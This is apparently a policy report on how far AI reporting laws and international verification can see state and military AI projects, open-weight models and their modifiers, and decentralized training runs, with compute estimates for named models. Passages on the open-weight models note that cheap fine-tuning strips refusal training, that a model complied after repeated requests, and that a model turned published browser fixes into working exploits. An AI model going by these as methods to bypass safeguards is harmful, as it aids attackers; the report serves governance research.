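California places its duties on a "person" who has trained a frontier model, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the same approach in New York. Both definitions leave out government bodies such as federal laboratories and the armed forces. Changing the definitions would not help much, because the US Constitution prevents states from regulating the federal government directly.

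Neither definition exempts a company that trains a model for the Pentagon. But California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a secrecy clause could end the duty to report. To protect national security, developers may also redact the documents they publish. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the law extends whistleblower protections, but an employee who knows classified information remains bound by federal secrecy law.

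Many federal laboratories fall between these two cases because private contractors run them. A limited liability company operates Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, where scientists design nuclear weapons. That company could qualify as a frontier developer, but it would have a strong defence against a state reporting duty. In 2022 a federal appeals court sided with a company that ran immigration detention centres for the federal government and had challenged California's ban on them. The court reasoned that a state may not control federal operations through contractors. A reporting duty interferes less than a ban, so the outcome isn't certain.

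Federal defence and intelligence agencies follow their own rules, according to *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense* (Cheverton, 2025), a paper for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. These rules may restrain what an agency does with AI, but they are no substitute for reporting to an outside body.

### What a company's report would reveal

How much a monitoring body can learn about a state project depends mostly on who does the training.

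If a state trains a model on its own machines, no company files a report about it. Companies supply the chips and perhaps build the data centre, but the reporting duties apply to developers, not suppliers. An outsider might learn from a press release or a budget that the machines exist, but not what the state trains on them.

If a contractor trains the model, there may be some evidence that it exists. Handing the model to a ministry should count as deployment, since the ministry is a third party. In New York, the contractor would then have to issue a transparency report by the date of the handover, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Even a heavily redacted report would reveal the model's existence. But for a secret project, the government would presumably write the contract to prevent that disclosure.

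If a military adapts a commercial model, the company's ordinary report covers only the original. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for national security research. A monitoring body could infer from the report on the commercial version that the laboratory had something at least as capable, but it would not learn whether the laboratory had trained the model further on classified data. New York requires a new report if the company makes a substantially modified version for the government, but a government that makes the changes itself does not have to file one.

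Other states may want to know how the military version of a model differs from the public one. Besliu describes how Anthropic resisted pressure from the Pentagon to remove safeguards that prevent the use of its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. A report on the public version of a model would describe its safeguards and could give a false impression of a military version without them.

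Military officials, by contrast, worry that hostile states could study registered models. Cheverton, whose paper the AI company PrimerAI sponsored, accepts that public registers could easily leave out models built for defence, but the commercial models underneath them would still be registered. Armed forces might therefore oppose detailed reports on ordinary commercial models too, and their opposition would weaken the monitoring of companies that are otherwise fully covered.

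### How large the known state projects are

Governments and universities used to own most of the world's large AI machines. In the dataset by Pilz and colleagues, companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025. The most powerful government machine, El Capitan at Livermore, had about 22 per cent of the performance of xAI's Colossus, the largest company-owned machine. The dataset is partial and is very unlikely to include secret clusters, so it is a better guide to the trend than to the current share.

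Epoch AI's newer ownership figures support the same conclusion. Owners other than the five large American companies and the Chinese companies hold about 24 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Governments own some of this, but so do universities, xAI and the many smaller cloud companies, so 24 per cent is a generous upper limit for what governments openly own.

The largest public programme is probably the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The department is to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories and use them to train AI models for research. As part of the programme, Nvidia and Oracle are to build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The table compares Solstice with other public machines, assuming that one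 training job occupies the whole machine at 40 per cent of peak speed and that a Blackwell chip equals 2.5 H100s.

| Machine | Location | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venado | Los Alamos, United States | 2,600 | 3 years |
| Alps | Lugano, Switzerland | 11,000 | 9 months |
| JUPITER | Jülich, Germany | 24,000 | 4 months |
| El Capitan | Livermore, United States | 44,000 | 66 days |
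| Solstice (announced) | Argonne, United States | 250,000 | 12 days |

Several governments could therefore train a model above the American threshold on machines they have announced. But these machines have many other users. Livermore would have to suspend nuclear weapons simulations on El Capitan for two months to complete a single run. A run on Solstice would be much easier to fit in, since it would take less than two weeks.

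The government-backed models with published details are far smaller. Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters, on 3.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Switzerland's Apertus, which two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025, took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Both are below even the European threshold. Their developers wanted people to use them, though, so these models are weak evidence of what a government might train in secret.

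European defence projects also look small. Besliu puts the budget of FaRADAI, which develops AI for military settings with little data, at €18 million. If the project spent about $20 million only on renting H100s at $2 an hour, it could perform roughly 1.4 × 10^25 operations, which is just above the European threshold and about a seventh of the American one. In practice it would have less to spend on computing because it must also pay salaries.

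Ownership figures understate how much computing power governments can use, because governments also rent from companies. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers. It plans to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, including in data centres for secret and top-secret work. All of this capacity would be counted as Amazon's in ownership figures, even if only the government used it. If all of it powered H100s and their cooling, at about 1.4 kilowatts each, it could run about 900,000 of them, or about a third of ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole of China, though some of the capacity will surely go to ordinary computing.

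Most publicly known military work with advanced AI seems to rely on commercial models. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. As long as this continues, company reports will show roughly how capable the underlying models are, though not what the armed forces do with them. These reports would become much less informative if governments started to train better models than companies do. Nothing in the public data suggests this has happened.

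### The claim of a secret Chinese programme

A secret programme would not appear in those figures, and some writers suspect that China has one. Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, points to a military complex under construction in south-west Beijing. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Citing Financial Times reporting, Webster says the site covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the size of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction.

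Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council writing in a personal capacity, argues that the site would suit a very large data centre. Heavy security would be easy to explain at a military headquarters. A nearby lake could supply cooling water and partly hide the heat. A single large campus would also avoid the delays of exchanging data between distant sites during training.

This evidence shows only that the site could hold a data centre, not that it does. Webster himself writes that he found no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there, in what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review. He adds that a government running a secret programme would try to conceal the evidence. That is true, but the same could be said of any large guarded site, including American ones.

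The supply of chips offers a better test. Webster has in mind training that uses hundreds of thousands or even millions of processors. If China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a secret campus with 300,000 would take more than a tenth of them, and one with a million would take over a third. Chinese AI companies already complain of shortages, so it would be hard to divert that many without someone noticing. But the estimate of China's total could be badly wrong, and a programme that used only one per cent of the country's chips, enough for a reportable training run, would leave hardly any trace.

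### Whether states would accept inspection

The obvious objection to monitoring military AI is that inspectors who could see what a military data centre was computing might learn what the armed forces can do, which problems they are working on and where their systems are weak, and might pass this on to a rival. A state that expects its rival to cheat has even less reason to admit inspectors. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this problem the transparency-security tradeoff and treat it as the central political difficulty for some agreements.

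Governments have been reluctant to accept obligations much weaker than data centre inspections. The Council of Europe's convention on AI involves no such inspections, yet Vogiatzoglou notes that it makes an exception for national security. States that insisted on an exemption from general principles are unlikely to volunteer for inspections.

Older treaties differ in how they treat military activity. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans its members, including their armed forces, from having chemical weapons, and required them to declare their stocks and destroy them under inspection. Members may still do military work that doesn't rely on a chemical's toxicity, and research protection such as gas masks. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, even a military base, though none has. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states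 keep nuclear weapons without having to accept inspections. Other members accept inspections of their peaceful nuclear material, but they may withdraw material for military uses other than weapons, such as submarine reactors, once they agree arrangements with the IAEA. An AI agreement that exempted its strongest members, as the nuclear treaty does, would not cover the armed forces of the United States and China.

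Harack and colleagues argue that inspectors may be able to check compliance with a rule without seeing the work itself. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that militaries will use AI for secret purposes and that future treaties may have to cover even those uses. Their scheme would need hardware built for verification in data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides have checked and trust to run confidential computations.

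In one possible check, the hardware records a cryptographic fingerprint of each job, a short code that anyone can recompute from the original data but that does not reveal the data. Inspectors later pick some jobs at random. The state sends the full records of those jobs to the trusted data centre, where a program repeats parts of the computation and compares the fingerprints. The inspectors receive only a yes or no, for example on whether the job was part of a training run above 10^26 FLOP, and never see the model or the data.

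Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on computation in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about weapons that contain AI, where they expect only limited verification even after those five years. That limit matters less for monitoring the training of large models, because training happens in data centres and an agreement about it would not require inspecting weapons.

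Persuading a military to let foreign-approved hardware into its most secret buildings would be harder, however little the hardware was supposed to reveal. Engineers would have to convince each side that the equipment could neither leak secrets nor report false data. The US-China dialogue has produced no commitment to build it. The scheme also applies only to data centres that a state declares, so finding hidden ones would still require other methods.

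Governments could begin by declaring only how many AI chips their armed forces and security agencies own or rent. The United States and Russia exchanged totals of warheads and launchers for about twelve years under the New START treaty without sharing weapon designs. Chip totals would be hard to check at first and would reveal nothing about individual models. But they would let a monitoring body calculate how much of a member's computing power it does not monitor, which it currently cannot do.

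## Open-weight models and those who modify them

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can copy, run and change the model. That developer may not have to report anything, because its training run stayed below every compute threshold or because it works in a country without a reporting duty. Downstream modifiers, the people who later alter the model, may be unknown to the developer and to every authority.

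### Estimating the compute of a published model

Developers of open-weight models often publish the number of parameters and the amount of training text, the only two inputs to the formula for training compute. Most large models now have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Only the parameters used for a given token, called active parameters, count in the formula.

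DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the Californian one. Epoch AI gives the same figure. Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which comes to 3.0 × 10^24. Neither company would have had to report these runs under a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26, wherever it was based.

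Open models have grown since then. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Moonshot did not disclose the training data at launch, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. By the same formula, K3 passed 10^25 FLOP if it trained on more than 16 trillion tokens, and 10^26 if it trained on more than 160 trillion. Epoch AI's estimate of 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the earlier Kimi K2.5 implies about 30 trillion training tokens. Training K3 on that many tokens would have taken 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

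| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California, New York, South Korea)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | No direct estimate; 1.9 × 10^25 if it used 30 trillion tokens | Probably | Very unlikely |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | No estimate | Probably, if it builds on K3 | Unlikely |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | 9.7 × 10^24 | No, by 3% | No |
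| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | No estimate | Unknown | Unknown |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi, China | No estimate | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI, France | No estimate | Unknown | Unknown |

Earlier models from the same companies are only a rough guide. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP for Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and, with low precision, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large 2. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B reached 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, so newer open models do not necessarily use more training compute.

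Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train DeepSeek V4 Pro is too close to the EU AI Act's threshold to show whether the model exceeds it. The Act counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, as well as for the main training run. The model is over the threshold if the estimate leaves out even a small amount of this additional compute, which only DeepSeek could confirm.

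When a developer withholds the facts, Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from benchmark scores. In a test on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B it gave 1.5 × 10^25 instead of 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly put the model above the European threshold. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, which do extra computation before they answer, so it can fill few of the blanks in the table.

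Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP has legal consequences even for a developer without an office in Europe. The EU AI Act lists direct download among the ways to place a model on the market, and its exemptions for open-source models exclude those that pose systemic risk, which it presumes above that threshold. Moonshot would therefore have to notify the European authorities if K3 passed the threshold, though they could enforce that duty much more easily against Mistral, which is based in Paris.

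American companies publish weights too. Nvidia and the start-up Reflection released open models in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. But the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing models reportedly does not cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

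### How far open models trail closed ones

The longer an open model lags behind the frontier, the more warning other companies' reports would give of its abilities. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated the average lag at four months.

The analysis used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. This test is generous, because the lag would grow to six months if the open model's central score had to be higher.

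Epoch AI gives two reasons why the gap between open and closed models may be larger than its estimate of four months. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Closed-model companies also keep some of their best models to themselves. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. The post also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and some hosts may serve a degraded version.

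For hacking, the best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, in two ways:

- On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier.
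- On simulated networks, the models had to carry out a whole attack without help. The main example has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a weaker Anthropic model that was also seven months older.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests. The networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI made no special effort to get the open models to perform at their best, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It warns that the result does not predict when open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

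Later tests suggest that open models have not closed the gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, then the best open model on its cyber index, trailed by six to seven months. Kimi K3 did poorly against American models in the joint British and American assessment but beat GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The methods differ too much to show a trend. The gap can also look smaller on another index. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

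A lag of four to eight months gives governments some warning, but open models can still do harm in the meantime. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to study Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

The warning could be longer than the measured lag if closed developers reported during training, because all these comparisons start from release dates. It could be shorter if an open developer made a sudden advance of its own.

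### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. It can teach the model a specialist subject or a style of writing, or remove its habit of refusing dangerous requests. It needs very little compute compared with the original run. Suppose someone fine-tunes Kimi K2 on 100 million tokens, about as much text as several hundred books:

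6 × 32 billion × 100 million ≈ 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP

A single H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed would need about 13 hours for this many operations, which would cost less than $30 at a rental price of $2 an hour. The modifier needs many chips at once to hold a model with a trillion parameters, and will waste some runs on mistakes. The real bill might be a hundred times higher, but a hobbyist could still afford it. The original training took about 150,000 times as many operations.

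Such a small change can greatly affect safety. AISI notes that anyone with access to the weights can often easily reverse refusal training, in which a developer teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Some modifiers would not need to do this, because the open models rarely refused tasks in AISI's hacking tests even without modification. When DeepSeek V4 Pro did refuse, it complied after a few repeated attempts. In November Baidu published the weights of ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, which it has not yet trained to hold a conversation and intends for developers to fine-tune, according to *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026), an article on the Vietnamese business news site CafeF.

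In distillation, a modifier trains a new model (the student) on worked answers from a stronger one (the teacher). The student can reach a given ability with much less training than the teacher needed. The modifier can generate the answers privately if the teacher is an open-weight model, but has to buy them through the developer's service if it is closed, and the teacher's developer may then notice an unusual volume of requests.

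The compute total depends on what one counts. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, but generating a token takes only about two, because the model does not adjust its parameters. A student model with 30 billion parameters that trains on a trillion tokens from Kimi K3 uses about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating those tokens takes K3 another 2.1 × 10^23, which brings the total to 4 per cent of the European threshold. K3's own training, which probably took more than 10^25 FLOP, would not appear in the student's total.

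### When a modifier becomes a developer

The European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 on when a downstream modifier takes on the duties of a model's provider. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. A modifier that exceeds that threshold has to document only its own changes, unless the model is classed as having systemic risk. In that case heavier duties apply, including notifying the authorities.

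For Kimi K2, a third of the original compute is 10^24 FLOP, or about $1.4 million of H100 time. The $30 fine-tune is about 50,000 times too small to meet that threshold. The test classifies modifiers by how much compute they use, which is a reasonable sign of new abilities but a poor sign of danger. The Commission still treats someone who removes a model's refusals for a few hundred dollars as an ordinary user.

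The guidelines also have a fallback for modifiers that cannot determine or estimate the original model's compute. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25. Otherwise it is a third of 10^23, the level at which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose. At the rental price above, these amounts of compute cost about $4.6 million and $46,000. A company that modifies a model with unknown compute may therefore not know which of these thresholds, a hundredfold apart, applies to it.

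A few modifiers do work on this scale. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a post by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5. The post also mentions that Cursor's Lee Robinson disclosed a split of compute between one quarter and three quarters. If Moonshot's original model accounts for one quarter of the compute, Epoch AI's estimate for K2.5 implies that Cursor added about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as the original, for a total of 2.3 × 10^25. If the original accounts for three quarters, Cursor added about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, almost exactly a third as much as the original. Cursor is therefore at or above the line for becoming a provider, and in the first case its model would also pass the European threshold.

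California would receive no report on Composer 2.5 on either reading, because the total is below 10^26 FLOP. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* notes that both states count later modifications along with the original run. Oddly, this means that if a developer released an open model that had taken 10^26 FLOP to train, a student who fine-tuned it for an afternoon would have a model above the threshold.

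The law probably does not make that student a frontier developer. It defines a developer by the computing power that the person used or intends to use, which suggests that only the modifier's own computing power counts. But then a modifier could add 9 × 10^25 FLOP to a model that somebody else trained with 9 × 10^25 and have no duty, although the finished model would be well above the threshold. No court has had to decide whether the original developer's computing power counts too, and no open model whose training computing power is known is large enough to raise the question.

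The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also treated a model as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from one and spent more than $5 million on computing. At $2 an hour for an H100, $5 million would buy about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a twenty-fifth of the ordinary threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December with amendments that removed the distillation clause by replacing the bill's definition with California's.

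The clause would have covered small companies that distil a frontier model into a cheaper one with similar abilities. In principle it could also have covered Chinese developers that distil American models, if they made the result available in New York. It would have been difficult to enforce, though, because a distilled model doesn't reliably show which model it was trained from. To prove distillation, the state would have needed the developer's training records or logs from the company whose model was distilled. Under the final law, a distilled model counts only if its own training compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

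### How many modified models there are

Nobody has a full count of modified models. The most useful figures come from Hugging Face, where uploaders can name the model they started from. Alibaba claimed in September 2025 that developers had made more than 170,000 derivatives of its Qwen models. By March 2026, Alibaba's models had more user-made variants than Google's and Meta's combined, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

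These figures overstate the number of modifiers in some ways, because one person can upload dozens of variants, and many variants are just compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware. But the figures omit every model that a company, a government or a criminal group has modified and kept private, and a monitoring body would most want to know about those. Download figures don't show how many of these private models exist. Xinhua reports more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-weight language models, which is more than the world's population, so automated systems must be downloading the same files repeatedly.

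The original developers know little more. According to Willison (2026), Kimi K3's licence requires a business to make a separate agreement with Moonshot only if it offers the model as a service and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot therefore learns the names of some large hosting companies, but a laboratory that downloads K3 and fine-tunes it on its own machines has no need under these terms to contact the company.

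Such a laboratory needs only modest hardware. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the world's largest open model by parameters. CafeF describes the model as a file of about 1.56 terabytes that runs on a server with around eight specialised Nvidia cards. Most people could not use it at home, but a small company could buy or rent such a server. A count of a country's large data centres would not include the server.

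### What publication reveals

Defenders of open models could reply that their developers are the easiest to monitor. Anyone can download an open model and test it, whereas a closed company decides what to tell regulators about its own. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with its rivals without needing a reporting law. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested the model and judged that it probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open model at its release. An international body with a few good engineers could test every major release, in China or anywhere else, and would learn more than it would from California's thin transparency reports.

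This argument is strong when applied to the original developers. Its main weakness is timing. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), offered the model as a paid service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. AISI was waiting for the weights before testing K3 on the same basis as the others. By then training was over, and Moonshot had been using an early version for its own engineering work. The European notice, by contrast, can be due before a training run starts.

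Publication is also voluntary. In August Alibaba announced that it would release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its first such release from its top line of models. Three months later it introduced Qwen4-Max as a subscription service, without giving a parameter count, test scores or any plan to publish the weights, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, a Korean news article. A monitoring body that relied on downloads would have lost track of Alibaba's best model when the company changed its commercial strategy. It might also lose track of a developer just when that developer's models became dangerous enough to keep private.

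Publication reveals almost nothing about the people who modify open-weight models. AISI points out that people can run copies "on private systems beyond monitoring", and that a developer cannot withdraw a model once it has released the weights. Hugging Face could report the variants that its users upload, but someone with a harmful purpose doesn't need to upload theirs.

A monitoring body could still learn a good deal about modifiers it never identifies by modifying models itself. It could download each leading model, fine-tune it to remove refusals and improve its hacking or biology skills, and then test the result. OpenAI did this with its own gpt-oss-120b before publishing the weights in August 2025. The tests would not show who had modified a model or why, but they would give a fair idea of what someone with a small budget could achieve. The estimate would need regular updates as people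 found better methods.

This approach works less well for modifiers on Cursor's scale, because a testing body could not afford to repeat their work. But they are easier to detect, because adding 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 16,000 H100s running for a month at 40 per cent of peak speed. A reporting duty on data centre operators would reveal a customer of that size, though not one who rents a single server for a weekend.

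## Training spread across many small clusters

A reporting duty on data centre operators works only if they have a large customer to report. Decentralized training, which means training one model on computers at many sites joined by ordinary internet links, could leave them with no such customer. Each site or machine in such a run is called a node. If every node is small, an authority that watches large clusters may miss the run. If the nodes also belong to different people, it may not be clear who should report it.

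The largest public run finished so far used about a twentieth of the compute that triggers the European duty to notify. Whether such runs matter for monitoring depends on how large they can get and who controls them.

### Why training needs fast links

In ordinary large-scale training, many copies of a model train in parallel. Each copy processes a different part of a batch of text and calculates how every parameter should change. The copies then exchange these changes, known as gradients, average them, and apply the same update before the next batch so that they stay identical.

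Clusters that train a model together must exchange a great deal of data. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that links inside a server carry hundreds of gigabytes a second, and links between servers in a data centre carry tens. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, thousands of times slower than the links between servers.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean for a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters. If each node sends and receives a 32-bit number for every parameter, one synchronization takes

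2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits a second ≈ 8 days

DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, in batches of about 63 million, so it needed roughly 235,000 synchronizations. If each synchronization took eight days, training would take about 5,000 years. A developer who wanted to keep each one under ten minutes could train a model with at most 600 million parameters.

The nodes in this example have to synchronize all 671 billion parameters, not just the 37 billion that are active for a given token. A mixture-of-experts design therefore reduces computation far more than it reduces traffic between nodes.

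Unreliable machines are another problem, because a synchronized run can only go as fast as the slowest one. Even in a professional data centre, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s. Volunteers who switch off their computers without warning make the problem much worse.

### Training over slow links

The simplest remedy is to synchronize less often. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues published DiLoCo, a method in which each node trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging the accumulated changes with the others. According to Epoch AI, they found that nodes could take up to 500 steps alone with only a small loss of quality. Synchronizing once every 500 steps would reduce the 5,000 years to about ten.

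Nodes can also send less data each time. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run in which each node divided most of its changes into blocks of 4,096 values and sent only the 64 largest from each block. The node rounded each of these to 2 bits and used another 12 bits to mark its position, so the saving was

(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146

The node kept what it had not sent and added it to the next round's changes, so small corrections eventually got through. By simple arithmetic, 146-fold compression would cut communication time in the DeepSeek example from ten years to less than a month, but nobody has trained a model of that size this way. Epoch AI notes that developers have yet to test many of these techniques at scale or in combination.

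A later version called Streaming DiLoCo also cuts the waiting time. Nodes exchange one part of the model at a time while they continue to train, instead of stopping to exchange the whole model at once.

All these methods still require every node to hold the whole model, which excludes most home computers. Developers can avoid this by splitting the model so that each node holds only a few layers, processes the text and passes the intermediate results to the node with the next layers. Nodes have to send these results for every small batch, so the results need heavy compression too. Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports that compression cut each transfer from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2 in a test by the company Macrocosmos.

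Splitting training across clusters gets easier as models grow. If engineers double the width of a model's layers, the computation in each layer goes up about fourfold, but the data passing between layers only doubles. Nodes training larger models therefore spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

Reinforcement learning, which usually comes after the main training run, is easier to spread out. The model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Nodes can generate these attempts independently, even with a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. The company Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by using more than 800 nodes to improve QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Generating attempts took about four times as much compute as updating the model. In California and New York, the work of all these nodes would count towards the threshold.

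### How much efficiency is lost

Nodes that train separately for long periods learn less from the same amount of computation. Epoch AI takes its estimate of this loss from a 2025 study by Charles and colleagues, in which going from one node to eight did as much harm as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, the loss at 10,000 nodes is

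1.5^(log 10,000 ÷ log 8) ≈ 1.5^4.4 ≈ 6

A decentralized run on 10,000 nodes would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to produce an equally good model. The sixfold figure is a rough guess, extrapolated from measurements on far fewer nodes.

Nodes also lose time waiting, though developers have reduced this loss a good deal. In INTELLECT-1, a 2024 training run, nodes spent about 82 per cent of the time computing. In Covenant-72B they spent 94.5 per cent, even though the model was seven times larger.

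### The main runs

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. It used up to 14 nodes with eight H100s each, and it chose who could take part. The nodes trained independently for about 38 minutes, or 100 steps, and then took about eight minutes to synchronize. Epoch AI rates the model roughly level with a small Alibaba model trained with similar compute, which suggests that distributing the training reduced quality only modestly.

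Anyone with the right hardware could help train Covenant-72B. Covenant AI launched the training run in September 2025 on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own currency, TAO, for contributing computing power. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of 16.9 and a maximum of 20 in each round. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds synchronizing.

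Covenant AI did not know these participants, so it needed a way to catch cheats. A program called Gauntlet tested submitted updates on small samples of text and rewarded those that improved the model. Each node had its own assigned text. Gauntlet gave a node a negative score if its update helped more with other text than with its own, on the assumption that the node had copied someone else's work.

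The finished model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. It answered 67.1 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023, but did worse on some other tests. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) wrote in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026".

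The participants who trained Covenant-72B were closer to a group of small professional clusters than to a crowd of hobbyists. Each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which Cruz says rent for about $50 an hour. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the participants as anonymous miners on home internet connections, and their connections may have been ordinary.

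Pluralis-8B is a better test of what hobbyists can do. Pluralis Research split the 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven stages and trained it on 500 billion tokens. Over 40 days, 330 nodes contributed, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. The network processed 63 per cent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster, and the model performed almost as well as one that Pluralis trained centrally for comparison.

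Keeping such an unstable network running was an achievement, but the network had little computing power. It processed about 170,000 tokens, or 8.8 × 10^15 operations, a second, which 22 H100s could match at 40 per cent of their peak speed. At that rate, it would take about 36 years to reach the European threshold.

| Run | Hardware | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
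| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14 nodes with eight H100s each | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B | Up to 20 nodes at a time, with at least eight B200s each | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B | 330 nodes in total, mostly consumer cards | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| Orion-100B | 48 A100s in five data centres | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 |

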